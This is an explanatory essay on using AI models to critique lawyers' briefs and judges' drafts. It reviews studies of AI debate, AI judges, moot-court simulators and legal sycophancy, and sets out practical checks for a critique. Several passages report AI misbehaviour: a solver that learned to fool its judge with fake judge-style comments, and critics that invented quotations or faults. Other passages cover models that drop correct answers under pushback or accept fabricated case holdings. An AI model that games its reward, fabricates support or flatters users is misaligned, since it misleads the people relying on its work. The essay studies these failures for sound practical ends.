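A lawyer who judges a debate about their own brief already believes it is sound, so they start out agreeing with the defender. No study here had authors judge debates about their own drafts. The nearest evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, who instructed model judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 16.7% to 5.6% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. Human judges with low initial confidence improved about 4 points more than confident ones, though this difference could be due to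 chance. A lawyer who has just finished a brief is probably confident and has more at stake than these participants, so a colleague would be a safer judge.

### Simulated trials with AI judges

Replacing the author with a model removes the author's stake in the draft but creates other problems. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) simulated trials in which models acted as advocates and judges, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about the result.

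Four advocate models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one argument from each side, written by different advocates, and chose a winner. The researchers tested 20 judges, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. Advocates argued for either side at random, so each would win about half its trials if argument quality made no difference. The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

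A stronger advocate might deserve to win if it finds a better legal point. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates summaries of the arguments from the real cases. This reduced the stronger advocates' advantage with 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments least persuasive, but neither graduate rated them lowest. The model judges therefore seem to respond partly to qualities that lawyers do not value.

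When the researchers repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties' order reversed, between 11% and 58% of the results also changed, depending on the judge. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the highest figure. It was also among the judges least affected by the strength of the advocate, but a judge can appear impartial in this way because it decides almost at random.

In a separate test, Suttle and Lillis gave each judge an argument against a decision it had already made. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed 11% of its decisions when it saw only the argument, but 55% when the conversation also included its earlier decision. The researchers attribute the difference to sycophancy and argue that a debate largely avoids it, because there is no single user's position to agree with.

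Someone using a model as judge should have the same model argue both sides and run each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two rulings differ, a person should decide. Software should also check every quotation against the draft and the record, as Khan and colleagues' software did with the story.

### Training by debate and prompting a debate

Most of these experiments only prompted models to debate. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments but did not train the debaters. Earlier training projects mostly used the same kind of reading task. For example, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to argue for assigned answers about a story the judge could not see.

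The most informative training experiment is in Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The experiment trained one model to act as both solver and critic on mathematics problems. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic argued that it was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of these votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

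Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that appeared to come from the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers produced an accuracy of 77.3%.

Early in training the critic often conceded, but later it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, because conceding earned less reward. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the weakened judge more reliable. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate with long critiques, so the researchers limited its critiques to 50–150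 words.

This training therefore improved the solver but gave the critic an incentive to invent faults. To get an honest critic, a developer could instead reward it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether the work is right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the known answers, but the critic improved only slowly. It learned much more easily when it only had to decide whether each solution was correct. This favours rewarding a critic of briefs for correct verdicts first and adding debate later.

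In *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) had models debate questions about contracts. Adding a judge model improved accuracy over the advocates alone in all three set-ups. The comparison does not show whether debate works better than a single reviewer.

Nobody appears to have trained models by having them debate professional drafts. A lawyer can still prompt two models to debate a brief, but should let the model attacking it concede, as the critic could in Elasky and colleagues' work. Otherwise that model will have to find fault even when the brief is sound.

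## Evidence from briefs, oral argument and judgments

Much of the evidence on critics comes from research papers, code and exam questions. The legal studies are fewer, and none tests a critic on a lawyer's own finished draft. They do test skills that such a critic needs, including anticipating a judge's questions and doubting a client's account.

### What advocates and judges need from a critic

Suppose the lawyer files the hearsay brief and an appeal judge drafts an opinion rejecting it. Both could ask an assistant to criticise their drafts. The lawyer wants the best attack opposing counsel could make, even a legally doubtful one, because the court might accept it, whereas the judge wants to know whether the decision is right.

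The same comment can therefore help a lawyer and mislead a judge. Suppose the assistant warns that the emails made no difference to the verdict because two witnesses gave the same evidence, but the witnesses actually said something different. The lawyer should still prepare an answer, since opposing counsel may make the same point, but a judge who believed the warning would decide the appeal on a mistake. An invented weakness of the kind Guttenbeil describes takes up some of a lawyer's time, but it could lead a judge to change a sound ruling.

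Testers also need a different answer key for each type of work. The opponent's brief shows which attacks the lawyer should have expected. Nothing in the case file settles whether a judge's decision was right, and a reversal shows only that a higher court disagreed.

In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Judge Scott Schlegel argues that an AI assistant's tendency to confirm the user's assumptions harms judges more than advocates. When a request suggests a conclusion, the assistant tends to argue for it. That may strengthen an advocate's work, because the advocate has already taken a side. But a judge who consults AI before reading the record and hearing the parties may stop thinking too early. Schlegel advises judges to start with questions they can already answer, such as those raised by a straightforward motion to suppress evidence.

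He offers this as a judge's observation, without data, and it applies better to drafting than to critique. An assistant helps the lawyer by strengthening the hearsay argument, but if it also confirms the claim on page 9, it helps lose the appeal. Another reason to worry more about judges is that the parties usually don't see a judge's draft until it has become the decision, whereas an advocate has an opponent who is paid to find mistakes.

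### Simulated questions from Supreme Court justices

Advocates rehearse for oral argument in moot courts, practice hearings in which colleagues or hired former judges act as the judges. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested whether models could play US Supreme Court justices, using transcripts of 62 cases from the first half of 2024. A simulator received the facts, the legal question, the exchange so far and the name of the next justice to speak, and had to write what that justice would say.

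The researchers compared eight simulators. Five used only a prompt, and the most demanding prompt included an instruction to challenge logical errors. The other three could also search the case files and look up the justices' voting records before responding. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

| Test | What the simulator had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
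| Broad issues | Touch on any part of a legal issue from the real argument | Five of eight simulators covered more than 60% |
| Fine-grained issues | Address every part of the issue | The best covered 41% |
| Faulty reasoning | Challenge a planted fallacy | The best caught over 80% in seven of ten categories |
| Decorum | Object when the advocate broke courtroom rules | The best objected less than 40% of the time |
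| Provocation | Object to political remarks at odds with the justice's views | Less than 10% |
| Switching sides | Notice that the advocate had conceded and was arguing for the opponent | Less than 10% |

Annotators also compared pairs of responses, some simulated and some real, and chose the more realistic one. They chose the best simulator's responses in 72 comparisons and rejected them in 31, while they chose the justices' real responses in 46 and rejected them in 55. This does not mean that the model asked better questions than the justices, because the simulators were told to probe the argument, whereas justices often make neutral remarks about procedure. None of the annotators had argued before an appeal court, so they may also have missed what an experienced advocate would notice.

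To measure coverage, the researchers had GPT-4o list the legal issues in 30 stretches of argument. Each simulator then responded to the advocate's opening statement 27 times, three times as each of the nine justices. In one tax case, the issue was whether an appeals office's determinations were formal and binding or informal and without future effect. A simulated question about whether such a determination could be appealed counted as broad coverage, even though it addressed only part of the issue.

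The 41% ceiling is only a rough guide to what an advocate would get. The simulators saw only the opening statement, while the justices could react to everything that followed, so the test was harder than a full rehearsal. But an advocate who runs a simulator once will get far fewer than 27 questions. The top scorer, gpt-oss-120b, also judged coverage and may have favoured its own phrasing. The measure also doesn't penalise questions on issues that no justice raised.

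The simulators asked a narrower range of questions than the justices did. *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang and colleagues' own summary, reports that simulators "almost never" ask hypothetical questions, although the paper records some under one of its three classification schemes. Hypotheticals test how far an argument extends. A justice might ask the lawyer whether an objection to one email would preserve a complaint about all the others. If the lawyer says yes, the justice can ask why an objection to invoices should not cover emails too, which exposes the weakness of that position.

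Switching sides is the most relevant of the three misconduct tests, because counsel can also concede their own case in a brief, for instance in a footnote admitting that they challenged only the invoices. Zhang and colleagues attribute the simulators' failure to object to sycophancy, but confusion may be part of the explanation. The gpt-oss-120b simulators often confused which side the advocate represented, so they could hardly notice a switch. The researchers also assumed that a real justice would object, without measuring how often justices do.

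The simulated questions were more combative than the real ones, but most simulators failed to challenge a complete concession. An advocate could therefore finish a hostile rehearsal wrongly believing that the argument had held up under serious testing.

Responding to a speech one turn at a time, as a simulator does, differs from reviewing a finished document. In a study closer to document review, *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) had a model read briefs and precedents, then write the questions that a federal appeals panel might ask. An issue that took up half of the briefs also took up about half of the questions, whereas judges often ask about what the parties have avoided. If neither side's brief mentions the missing objection, a model that follows the briefs this way is unlikely to raise it.

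Ho and Martin recount that Neal Katyal, a former acting Solicitor General, prepared for the 2025 tariffs case with an AI system and described one of its predicted questions as "almost verbatim" what a justice asked. The number of wrong predictions matters too, however impressive a single success looks. The law professor Josh Blackman has objected that many of the system's questions matched the real ones only in topic, which is consistent with the gap between 60% and 41% in the Princeton results.

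### Taking the client's account as the premise

*DLawBench*, released in June 2026, tests the habit that Schlegel describes. Legal experts divided 461 Chinese and US court opinions into pairs of statements about the facts, one giving what a party believed and the other what the court record supported. For about 69% of the facts, the two statements conflicted or the court had found the party's version incomplete. A model playing a lawyer had up to ten turns to question a simulated client, who knew only the party's version. The model then wrote a legal memo, which a panel of model judges compared with both versions.

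The main sign of sycophancy in *DLawBench* is a gap between two scores. Fact coverage is the share of facts the model collected, whether or not it understood them correctly. Fact resolution is the share the memo handled correctly in light of the court record. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, scored 84% for coverage and 58% for resolution. Grok 4.1 Fast collected almost as many facts (81%) but resolved only 44%.

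In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts, and the interview supported every claim in its memo, but it resolved only 10% of the facts and none of the legal issues. It had adopted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first testing whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. Checking the memo against the interview would not have revealed this problem.

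Models also filled gaps in the facts in the client's favour. In a dispute over an online report, an evasive client never properly explained where the report came from or whether a photograph identified anyone. Kimi K2.6 treated the report as fabricated and the photograph as identifying someone.

The gap between the scores probably reflects weak legal reasoning as well as sycophancy. *DLawBench* varies how clients behave but always gives the model the client's version of events, so the results don't show whether the model would judge the same facts better if they came from a neutral source. Models did worst with deferential or reluctant clients and much better with challenging ones. If a tendency to please the client were the main problem, one might expect the reverse.

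When interviewing clients, the best model asked only 58% of the follow-up and verification questions that experts considered necessary. Interviewing a client differs from criticising a draft, but a brief also presents one side's account as fact. A model criticising a brief would fail in the same way if it never asked to see the transcript.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* describes a current lawsuit that alleges similar behaviour outside the laboratory. Nippon claims that ChatGPT endorsed a litigant's reading of a letter and helped her challenge a settlement.

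### Giving way to ordinary disagreement

*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines how models respond when someone disputes their correct legal answers. Models answered 180 questions, mostly on US law, including bar-exam-style questions and questions about contract clauses. The researchers then disputed the answers without offering legal support. In some challenges they simply disagreed, and in others they claimed professional authority.

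Across 6,305 exchanges, models abandoned initially correct answers 62.1% of the time. On four-option questions, they adopted the researchers' suggested wrong answer 49.6% of the time.

A model's apparent safety depended on the kind of pressure. One model ranked second-safest on a score that gave extra weight to claims of authority, but it withstood a full sequence of challenges on fewer than 7% of questions, losing most of its correct answers to ordinary disagreement before anyone mentioned a credential. The model that best resisted claims to be an attorney still changed its answer on 70.7% of questions when the user simply disagreed. A law firm that tests an assistant only against claims like "I'm a senior partner" could choose one that changes its answer when the partner disagrees without mentioning rank.

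The 7% figure counts only answers that the model kept through a whole sequence of challenges, so it is not comparable with results from a single challenge. A model that kept its answer 60% of the time at each of five challenges would keep only about 8% of its answers through all five.

At the average rate, this kind of pushback would still lower the accuracy of a typical model in the study. The models initially answered between 60.0% and 68.9% of questions correctly. If a model starts with 65 right answers out of 100 and abandons 62.1% of them, it loses about 40. It has only 35 wrong answers to correct, so its accuracy would fall even if it corrected them all.

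The questions were short and had fixed answers, and the challenges were deliberately baseless. A lawyer defending a draft, however, usually gives a reason, and a critic can support its comment by quoting the draft. The results are therefore more useful for choosing how to test a critic than for predicting how often it will withdraw a sound criticism of a brief.

### A fabricated holding

A user can also mislead a model without disagreeing with it, by including a false statement of law in a question. Ho and Martin had a model answer the judges' questions from *TikTok v. Garland*, a case before the federal appeals court in Washington. Many of its answers were impressive. When asked to distinguish one precedent, it immediately made arguments that the government's lawyer had developed only after further questioning.

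Another question gave a fabricated account of what the court decided in *Holder*, an important precedent on how far courts should defer to Congress and the executive on national security. The model accepted the account and reasoned from it. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens. If a judge's draft opinion misreads a precedent and the critic accepts that reading, the critic may improve the reasoning but leave the error that makes the decision wrong.

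*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests this kind of failure more systematically, using misleading material that looks authoritative. As the researchers added more of it, accuracy on legal questions fell from 35.7% to 14.8%. On medical questions it fell less, from 65.2% to 50.5%. Larger models gained more from correct sources but were worse at resisting false ones. A more capable critic may therefore be more easily misled by a misquoted case in the draft, unless it checks the original.

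Some models were unexpectedly resilient when asked to pick the incorrect answer. That task is closer to a critic's job, so asking a model which statements of law in a draft are wrong may work better than asking whether the conclusion follows. Nobody appears to have tested this on opinions or briefs.

### How judges use AI

Few judges seem to use AI to criticise their own drafts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

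| Use in judicial work | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last two figures represent two judges each. The list of uses had no option for criticising one's own draft, so some judges may do this without appearing in the table. About half of the judges said they did not use AI in their work, yet 15 of them had earlier reported using at least one tool. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, and only six appeals judges did.

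The comments show more clearly how judges use these tools. One judge sometimes raises a question while discussing a case and suggests getting a "first cut" at the answer from AI. Another allows clerks to use it for research but not for reasoning or writing. Several use it for background before they begin conventional research. Schlegel thinks AI can most easily shape a judge's analysis at this early stage. But looking up an unfamiliar technology is less risky than asking who should win.

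A third of judges permit or encourage AI use by their staff, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a separate report by the National Center for State Courts on early adopters, who found AI most useful for administrative work such as planning events and drafting speeches.

Judges in the federal survey used specialised legal products more than general assistants. They most often reported using Westlaw's AI research tools (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%), and only one reported using Claude. Results for general-purpose models may therefore be a poor guide to the tools judges have. Ho and Martin report that in their own legal research tests, Westlaw and Lexis tools often did worse than general models.

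According to Ho and Martin, two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing fabricated material. One order attributed invented quotations to the defendants and described motions as denied when courts had granted them. A critic with access to the case files could catch such errors without judging the law. Deciding whether a ruling is right is harder, partly because AI models acting as judges tend to favour the stronger advocate, as Suttle (2026) recounts in *Judge Dread?*.

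### Revising one's own draft after AI critique

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study in which practising lawyers or judges revised their own drafts after an AI critique. The closest is a trial with about 100 law students, which Minnesota Law describes in *Research Insights*. The students first wrote a memo without AI, applying the law to a client's problem, and then revised it with AI. Weaker memos often improved, but stronger ones sometimes got worse.

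Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* adds that students had 20 minutes for the revision and used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers concluded that lawyers should avoid using AI under artificially tight deadlines or when mentally tired. This advice is plausible, but the trial had no group that revised without AI, so it could not separate the effects of AI and the deadline.

Chance may also explain part of the pattern, since memos with a lucky first grade tend to score lower the second time and unlucky ones higher. The students could also let the AI rewrite their text, so the results do not show what happens when it only points out faults. *Write, AI, Revise* (Reiter, 2025) proposes teaching students to use AI feedback to assess their own writing before they revise, but this is a teaching method, not a trial.

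Other experiments involve documents that someone else wrote. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI assistant made people faster and more accurate at reviewing requests for judgment against debtors who had not responded. It also describes an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This gives some support for building AI critics that mark the exact sentence with a problem instead of summarising the brief's weaknesses, although a lawyer who wrote the sentence may be less willing to see the problem.

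## Checking one critique for substance

Published tests of critics rely on a list of known faults. A professional who receives a critique of a real draft has no such list but must still decide which comments to act on. The checks below are based partly on research into grading critiques and partly on reasoning, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

Suppose a grocery chain is suing the contractor that maintained its cold store, which broke down and spoiled the stock. The contractor won't hand over its maintenance records, so the grocer's lawyer drafts a two-page motion asking a US federal court to order the contractor to produce them. The draft has eleven numbered paragraphs and includes the grocer's original request for the records as an exhibit. The lawyer asks an AI assistant for a critique and gets seven numbered points.

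### Getting comments that the lawyer can check

The lawyer should first hide who wrote the draft. If the conversation began with "my motion", it is worth repeating the request in a new session without memory and describing the document only as a motion that a party plans to file. Saying that opposing counsel wrote it would replace one cue with another. Tests by Sharma and colleagues support this step well. Feedback in those tests changed with the claimed author, although the texts were short and not legal.

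Next, the lawyer asks for a neutral summary of the motion's request, grounds and evidence, and checks it against the draft. Suppose the summary gives February 28 as the end of discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. According to paragraph 2, discovery ends on June 30, and February 28 was the deadline for adding parties. Within a minute, the lawyer has learned that any criticism based on the wrong date will be false. The summary should also separate what the lawyer asserts from what the exhibit shows, since a critic that accepts the lawyer's account is unlikely to test it.

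The case for a summary rests mostly on reasoning. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice among university writing tutors, who tell students how a reader would take their text, but it does not test whether this makes criticism more accurate. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Lan and colleagues, who trained critics to describe the task before criticising an answer. Without that description, GPT-4's rating of the critiques fell from 5.71 to 5.12 out of 10.

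The third step is to require every criticism to quote the passage, state the consequence and propose a repair. For an omission, the critic should say where the missing material belongs. The quotation lets the lawyer check the comment, the consequence shows whether the problem matters, and the repair makes some of the later tests possible. *PRAIB* (2026) modestly supports quoting. AI reviews that referred more often to particular parts of a paper mostly scored higher for identifying the problem precisely. This evidence is partly circular, because the score rewards comments for saying where the problem is.

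A proposed fix is weak evidence that a critique has substance, because AI reviewers suggest one for almost every weakness they raise. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers proposed an action for 97% to 100% of the weaknesses they raised, compared with 69% for human reviewers.

*Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) rates how specific a comment is on a five-point scale. A comment gets 5 if the author can tell both which passage it concerns and what is wrong there, 4 if only the passage is clear, 3 if only the problem is clear, and 1 if neither is. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) also treats the location as more important than the problem. A lawyer might disagree with this ranking, because "paragraph 10 is weak" would get 4, while an accurate warning that a long brief somewhere contradicts its own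 exhibit could get only 3.

The lawyer then checks whether the text already answers the criticism. The best evidence for this step comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists graded 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Of 260 comments the scientists made about the AI reviewers' weaknesses, 37 were about reviewers saying something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of air pollution in China for not correcting for a known bias in climate models. A scientist pointed to the eight lines and the equation that made the correction.

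The lawyer can reread a two-page motion. For a longer document, the lawyer can ask a model in a new conversation to quote any passage that deals with the point, then confirm that the quotation is in the draft. A passage that only partly deals with the point should not count, because the remaining gap may be a real fault.

Finally, the request should allow "no serious fault found" as an answer, so that the critic does not have to invent a fault. This advice rests on Guttenbeil's experience, not a measurement. The answer is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 20% of motions have a serious fault, and the critic reports one in 60% of those motions and in 10% of the sound ones. An answer of "no serious fault found" then lowers the chance of a serious fault only from 20% to 10%.

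### Splitting and sorting the comments

The first of the seven points is that the motion is "procedurally defective" for two reasons: there is no certification that counsel tried to settle the dispute before filing, and the grocer requested the records after discovery had closed. Only the first reason is correct. A lawyer who judged the point as a whole might dismiss both, so each reason needs to be judged separately. Splitting this point brings the total to eight comments.

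*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why an overall verdict is a poor guide to the reasons behind it. The researchers trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for a bad reason. One model was rewarded for correctly covering the main reasons people gave, yet GPT-5.5 judged that in 17% of its correct choices, the critique had too little in common with those reasons. Without that reward, the figure was 26%. Similarly, an assistant could be right that a motion is not ready to file but wrong about every fault it lists.

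To grade critiques, Li and colleagues had a model split each one into single claims, each with an exact quote. The model had to keep weak and repeated claims, and it was not shown which critic had written them. A lawyer can use the same rules to prevent a summary from making the critique look better than it is.

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study graded each criticism in a fixed order: whether it was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether it came with enough evidence. An incorrect criticism needed no further grading. Applied to the motion, the first two questions give this result:

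| | Comment | What the lawyer finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing certifies that counsel tried to settle the dispute first, so the court may deny the motion | Federal rules require the certification, and the draft has none | Real and serious |
| 2 | Paragraph 10 seeks records since 2019, but the grocer originally requested only those from 2024 and 2025 | The exhibit confirms this, and the court may refuse to order more than the grocer requested | Real and serious |
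| 3 | Paragraph 7 contains a 70-word sentence | True, but the meaning is clear | Real but trivial |
| 4 | The draft has both "March 3rd" and "June 30" | True | Real but trivial |
| 5 | More supporting authority would strengthen the argument | True of most short motions | Real but trivial |
| 6 | The motion does not explain why the records matter | Paragraph 6 explains it | Already answered |
| 7 | The motion ignores the contractor's objection that finding the records would be too much work | Paragraph 8 quotes its manager, who testified that they are all in one database | Already answered |
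| 8 | The grocer requested the records after discovery closed | Discovery is still open | False |

Judging whether a criticism is significant is harder than judging whether it is correct. When two scientists graded the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness in 86% of cases but on significance in only 60%. Even the 86% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the criticisms were correct, and someone who marked them all correct would have agreed with a scientist about as often.

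Judging how serious a criticism is also requires knowing the field. The scientists' most common complaint, accounting for 54 of the 260 comments, was that AI reviewers criticised things specialists accept as normal. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The specialist agreed that the details were missing, but explained that the laboratory keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. A lawyer who rarely appears in a particular court should therefore ask a colleague who appears there often whether a comment matters.

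### Precision and severity

Five of the eight comments describe real faults, so the critique's precision is 5/8, or about 63%. Only two of the eight, or 25%, are worth more than a minute of the lawyer's time.

Suppose another assistant returns eight correct comments, all on spelling and punctuation. Its precision is 100%, but the court may still deny the motion if the lawyer fixes only those errors. To compare the two critiques by severity, the lawyer could give each comment 10 points if it identifies a serious fault, 1 if it identifies a trivial one, and −1 if it is false or already answered.

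| Measure | Original critique | Spelling critique |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 63% | 100% |
| Share of comments that are serious | 25% | 0% |
| Penalty under Lan and colleagues' labels (lower is better) | 16 | 0 |
| Score weighted by severity | 2 × 10 + 3 − 3 = 20 | 8 |

The weights are arbitrary, but the original critique scores higher as long as a serious fault counts for more than four trivial ones. If a colleague considered comment 2 trivial because the judge could narrow the order, the original would still lead 11 to 8.

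The penalties in the third row come from the labels that Lan and colleagues used to select comments for training. A comment gets 5 penalty points if it criticizes something that isn't wrong, 4 if it describes a fault inaccurately or suggests a bad repair, 2 if it names the wrong type of fault, and 1 if it misjudges the fault's severity or makes a reasonable suggestion that would not improve the text. A correct and helpful comment gets 0. In the example, comments 6, 7 and 8 get 5 each and comment 5 gets 1. These labels can help the lawyer notice that a comment is right about a fault but wrong about the repair. However, finding something important doesn't lower the total, so the spelling critique looks better.

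The order of a critic's comments may also be a poor guide to their importance. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that AI reviewers treat a paper's main text and appendix as one unit, which can draw attention away from the main contribution. The researchers did not check whether the comments on appendices were valid, and their human and AI reviews were of different papers.

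### Tests for cosmetic criticism

Some comments are hard to classify just by reading them. The lawyer can start by asking whether the comment would be equally true of a different document, preferably a sound one of the same kind. Comment 5 would be, since almost any short motion could cite another case. Comment 1 would not, because a sound motion to compel includes the certification. Asking only whether the wording could be reused isn't enough, because Comment 1's wording would fit every motion that lacks the certification.

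Liang, Zhang and colleagues ran this test on thousands of papers in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023). For papers in *Nature* journals, GPT-4's comments overlapped with an individual human reviewer's by 30.85% on average. When the researchers swapped the feedback between papers in the same journal and category, the overlap fell to 0.43%. For papers at a machine-learning conference, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%, so up to a tenth of the original overlap there may have come from generic comments. These averages suggest that most of the shared points were specific to the paper, but any single comment could still be generic.

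Another test is whether the critic drops a comment once the lawyer fixes the problem. The grocer's lawyer called opposing counsel before drafting the motion, so the lawyer can easily add a truthful certification. When the critic reviews the corrected copy in a new conversation, it should no longer raise comment 1. If the lawyer adds two cases in response to comment 5 and the critic again asks for more authority, that comment fails the test because the lawyer has no way to resolve it.

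Reviews also vary by chance, so asking a direct question about both versions, such as whether the motion includes the certification, is more reliable than comparing two full reviews. The test follows the logic of matched pairs, but nobody appears to have measured how well it works on a single critique. It also can't show that a fault matters, since comment 4 would disappear once the dates matched, whether or not the mismatch mattered.

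If a review finds few problems, the lawyer can decide how far to trust it by planting faults in copies of the document and seeing whether the critic finds them. The lawyer could delete the manager's testimony from one copy and misstate the date of the request in another. Published tests support this method, but finding one planted fault is weak evidence that a critic is reliable. With five copies, each containing a different serious fault, a critic that usually finds 80% of such faults has a 74% chance of finding at least four, while one that finds 30% has a 3% chance. At least two of the five faults should be omissions, because critics often miss them.

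The lawyer can also ask a different company's model to review the draft without showing it the first critique. Lan and colleagues kept their critic models separate because they had found that one model's critique easily influenced another's. If the second model also raises comment 2, that is some support for the comment. It is better evidence than the first model's answer when asked if it is sure, since models sometimes withdraw correct criticisms under pressure.

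However, AI models tend to notice the same things. Kim and colleagues compared each criticism from one reviewer with each from another, and found that the two made the same point in 21% of comparisons between AI reviewers and 3% of those between human reviewers. Two models could therefore agree because they share a mistake. A second model's failure to mention a point is also weak evidence against that point. About 82% of the AI reviewers' criticisms that no human raised were correct, compared with 84% of those that a human also raised.

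In the most demanding test, two colleagues who know the procedural rules read the original and revised motions in random order, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer and why. Their reasons matter because a preference for the new version's shorter sentences would not confirm comment 1.

Whoever revises the draft should change only what the critique identifies, so that unrelated improvements don't affect the comparison. Li and colleagues gave their editing models the same rule. Lan and colleagues' work offers indirect support for judging critiques by revisions. When they stopped checking that the preferred critique led to better revisions, GPT-4's rating of their trained critic's critiques fell from 6.07 to 4.84 out of 10. Models made and scored those revisions, so the result doesn't show how well human readers would judge a motion. Two readers are also a small sample, because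 even if neither could tell the versions apart, both would choose the revised one 25% of the time.

### A checklist for omissions

None of these tests reveals a fault that the critique missed. Suppose the court's local rules require a motion to quote the disputed request and the objection in full, but the draft only paraphrases the objection. None of the eight comments covers this.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) shows that models have difficulty detecting omissions. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, gave 14 models both versions, and asked what was missing. The best model's F1 score averaged 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40.0% on code. When the researchers instead inserted text that did not belong, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

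In another experiment, marking each place where text had been deleted raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that models struggle because a deletion leaves nothing for them to attend to. A checklist may help for the same reason, since it gives the model a written question about each possible omission. This is an extrapolation, because the markers showed exactly where text was missing, while a checklist only lists what to look for. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

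For this motion, the checklist could be:

- the rule that allows the court to grant the request;
- every condition in that rule and in the court's local rules, including certifications, deadlines and required quotations;
- an exhibit or testimony for each factual claim;
- a match between what the motion seeks and what the client originally requested;
- an answer to each of the other side's objections;
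- any binding decision that goes against the client.

The critic must fill each line of the checklist with a quotation from the draft or the word "missing". The lawyer should take the items from the rules or a trusted form, because a model that writes its own checklist may leave out the same things it overlooks in the draft. A clinician's list could include allergies, kidney function and follow-up, and a researcher's could include excluded participants and unreported measures. A missing item is not always a fault. For example, a lawyer's draft may cite no binding decision against the client because none exists.

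### What the checks cost

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on 109 sessions, or about 4.3 hours per paper. That is about seven minutes per criticism, including those that two scientists graded. A lawyer checking criticisms of their own two-page motion should be faster because they already know the text. The times below are rough estimates.

| Check | Time | When it is worth doing |
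|---|---|---|
| New session, neutral request and summary | 5 minutes | Always |
| Splitting and checking eight comments | 25 minutes | Always |
| Omission checklist | 10 minutes | Whenever a missing item could defeat the document's purpose |
| Different-document test | 2 minutes | When a comment sounds vague |
| Repair and second review | 15 minutes | When it is unclear whether a repair is sufficient |
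| Different model | 10 minutes | When a serious comment is hard to check directly |
| Five planted faults | 1 hour | Once for each critic and type of document, and again when the model changes |
| Two blind readers | 1 hour in total | When the critique led to a major rewrite |

All eight checks would take about three hours, which is too much for most two-page motions. The first three take 40 minutes and would catch every problem in this example. Some comments need even less checking. Making the dates consistent takes a few seconds and can do no harm, so the lawyer should just do it. A comment that would require a new argument deserves more checking, because acting on it if it's wrong could waste a day and damage a sound draft.

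Long critiques need a different approach. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 points, compared with 11 for human reviewers. At seven minutes each, 36 points would take more than four hours to check. The lawyer can first read only the consequence stated for each point, then pick out the points that could lose the motion and check those against the text and the rules, so that the least important points are the ones left unchecked if time runs out.

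## Field trials with clinicians and peer reviewers

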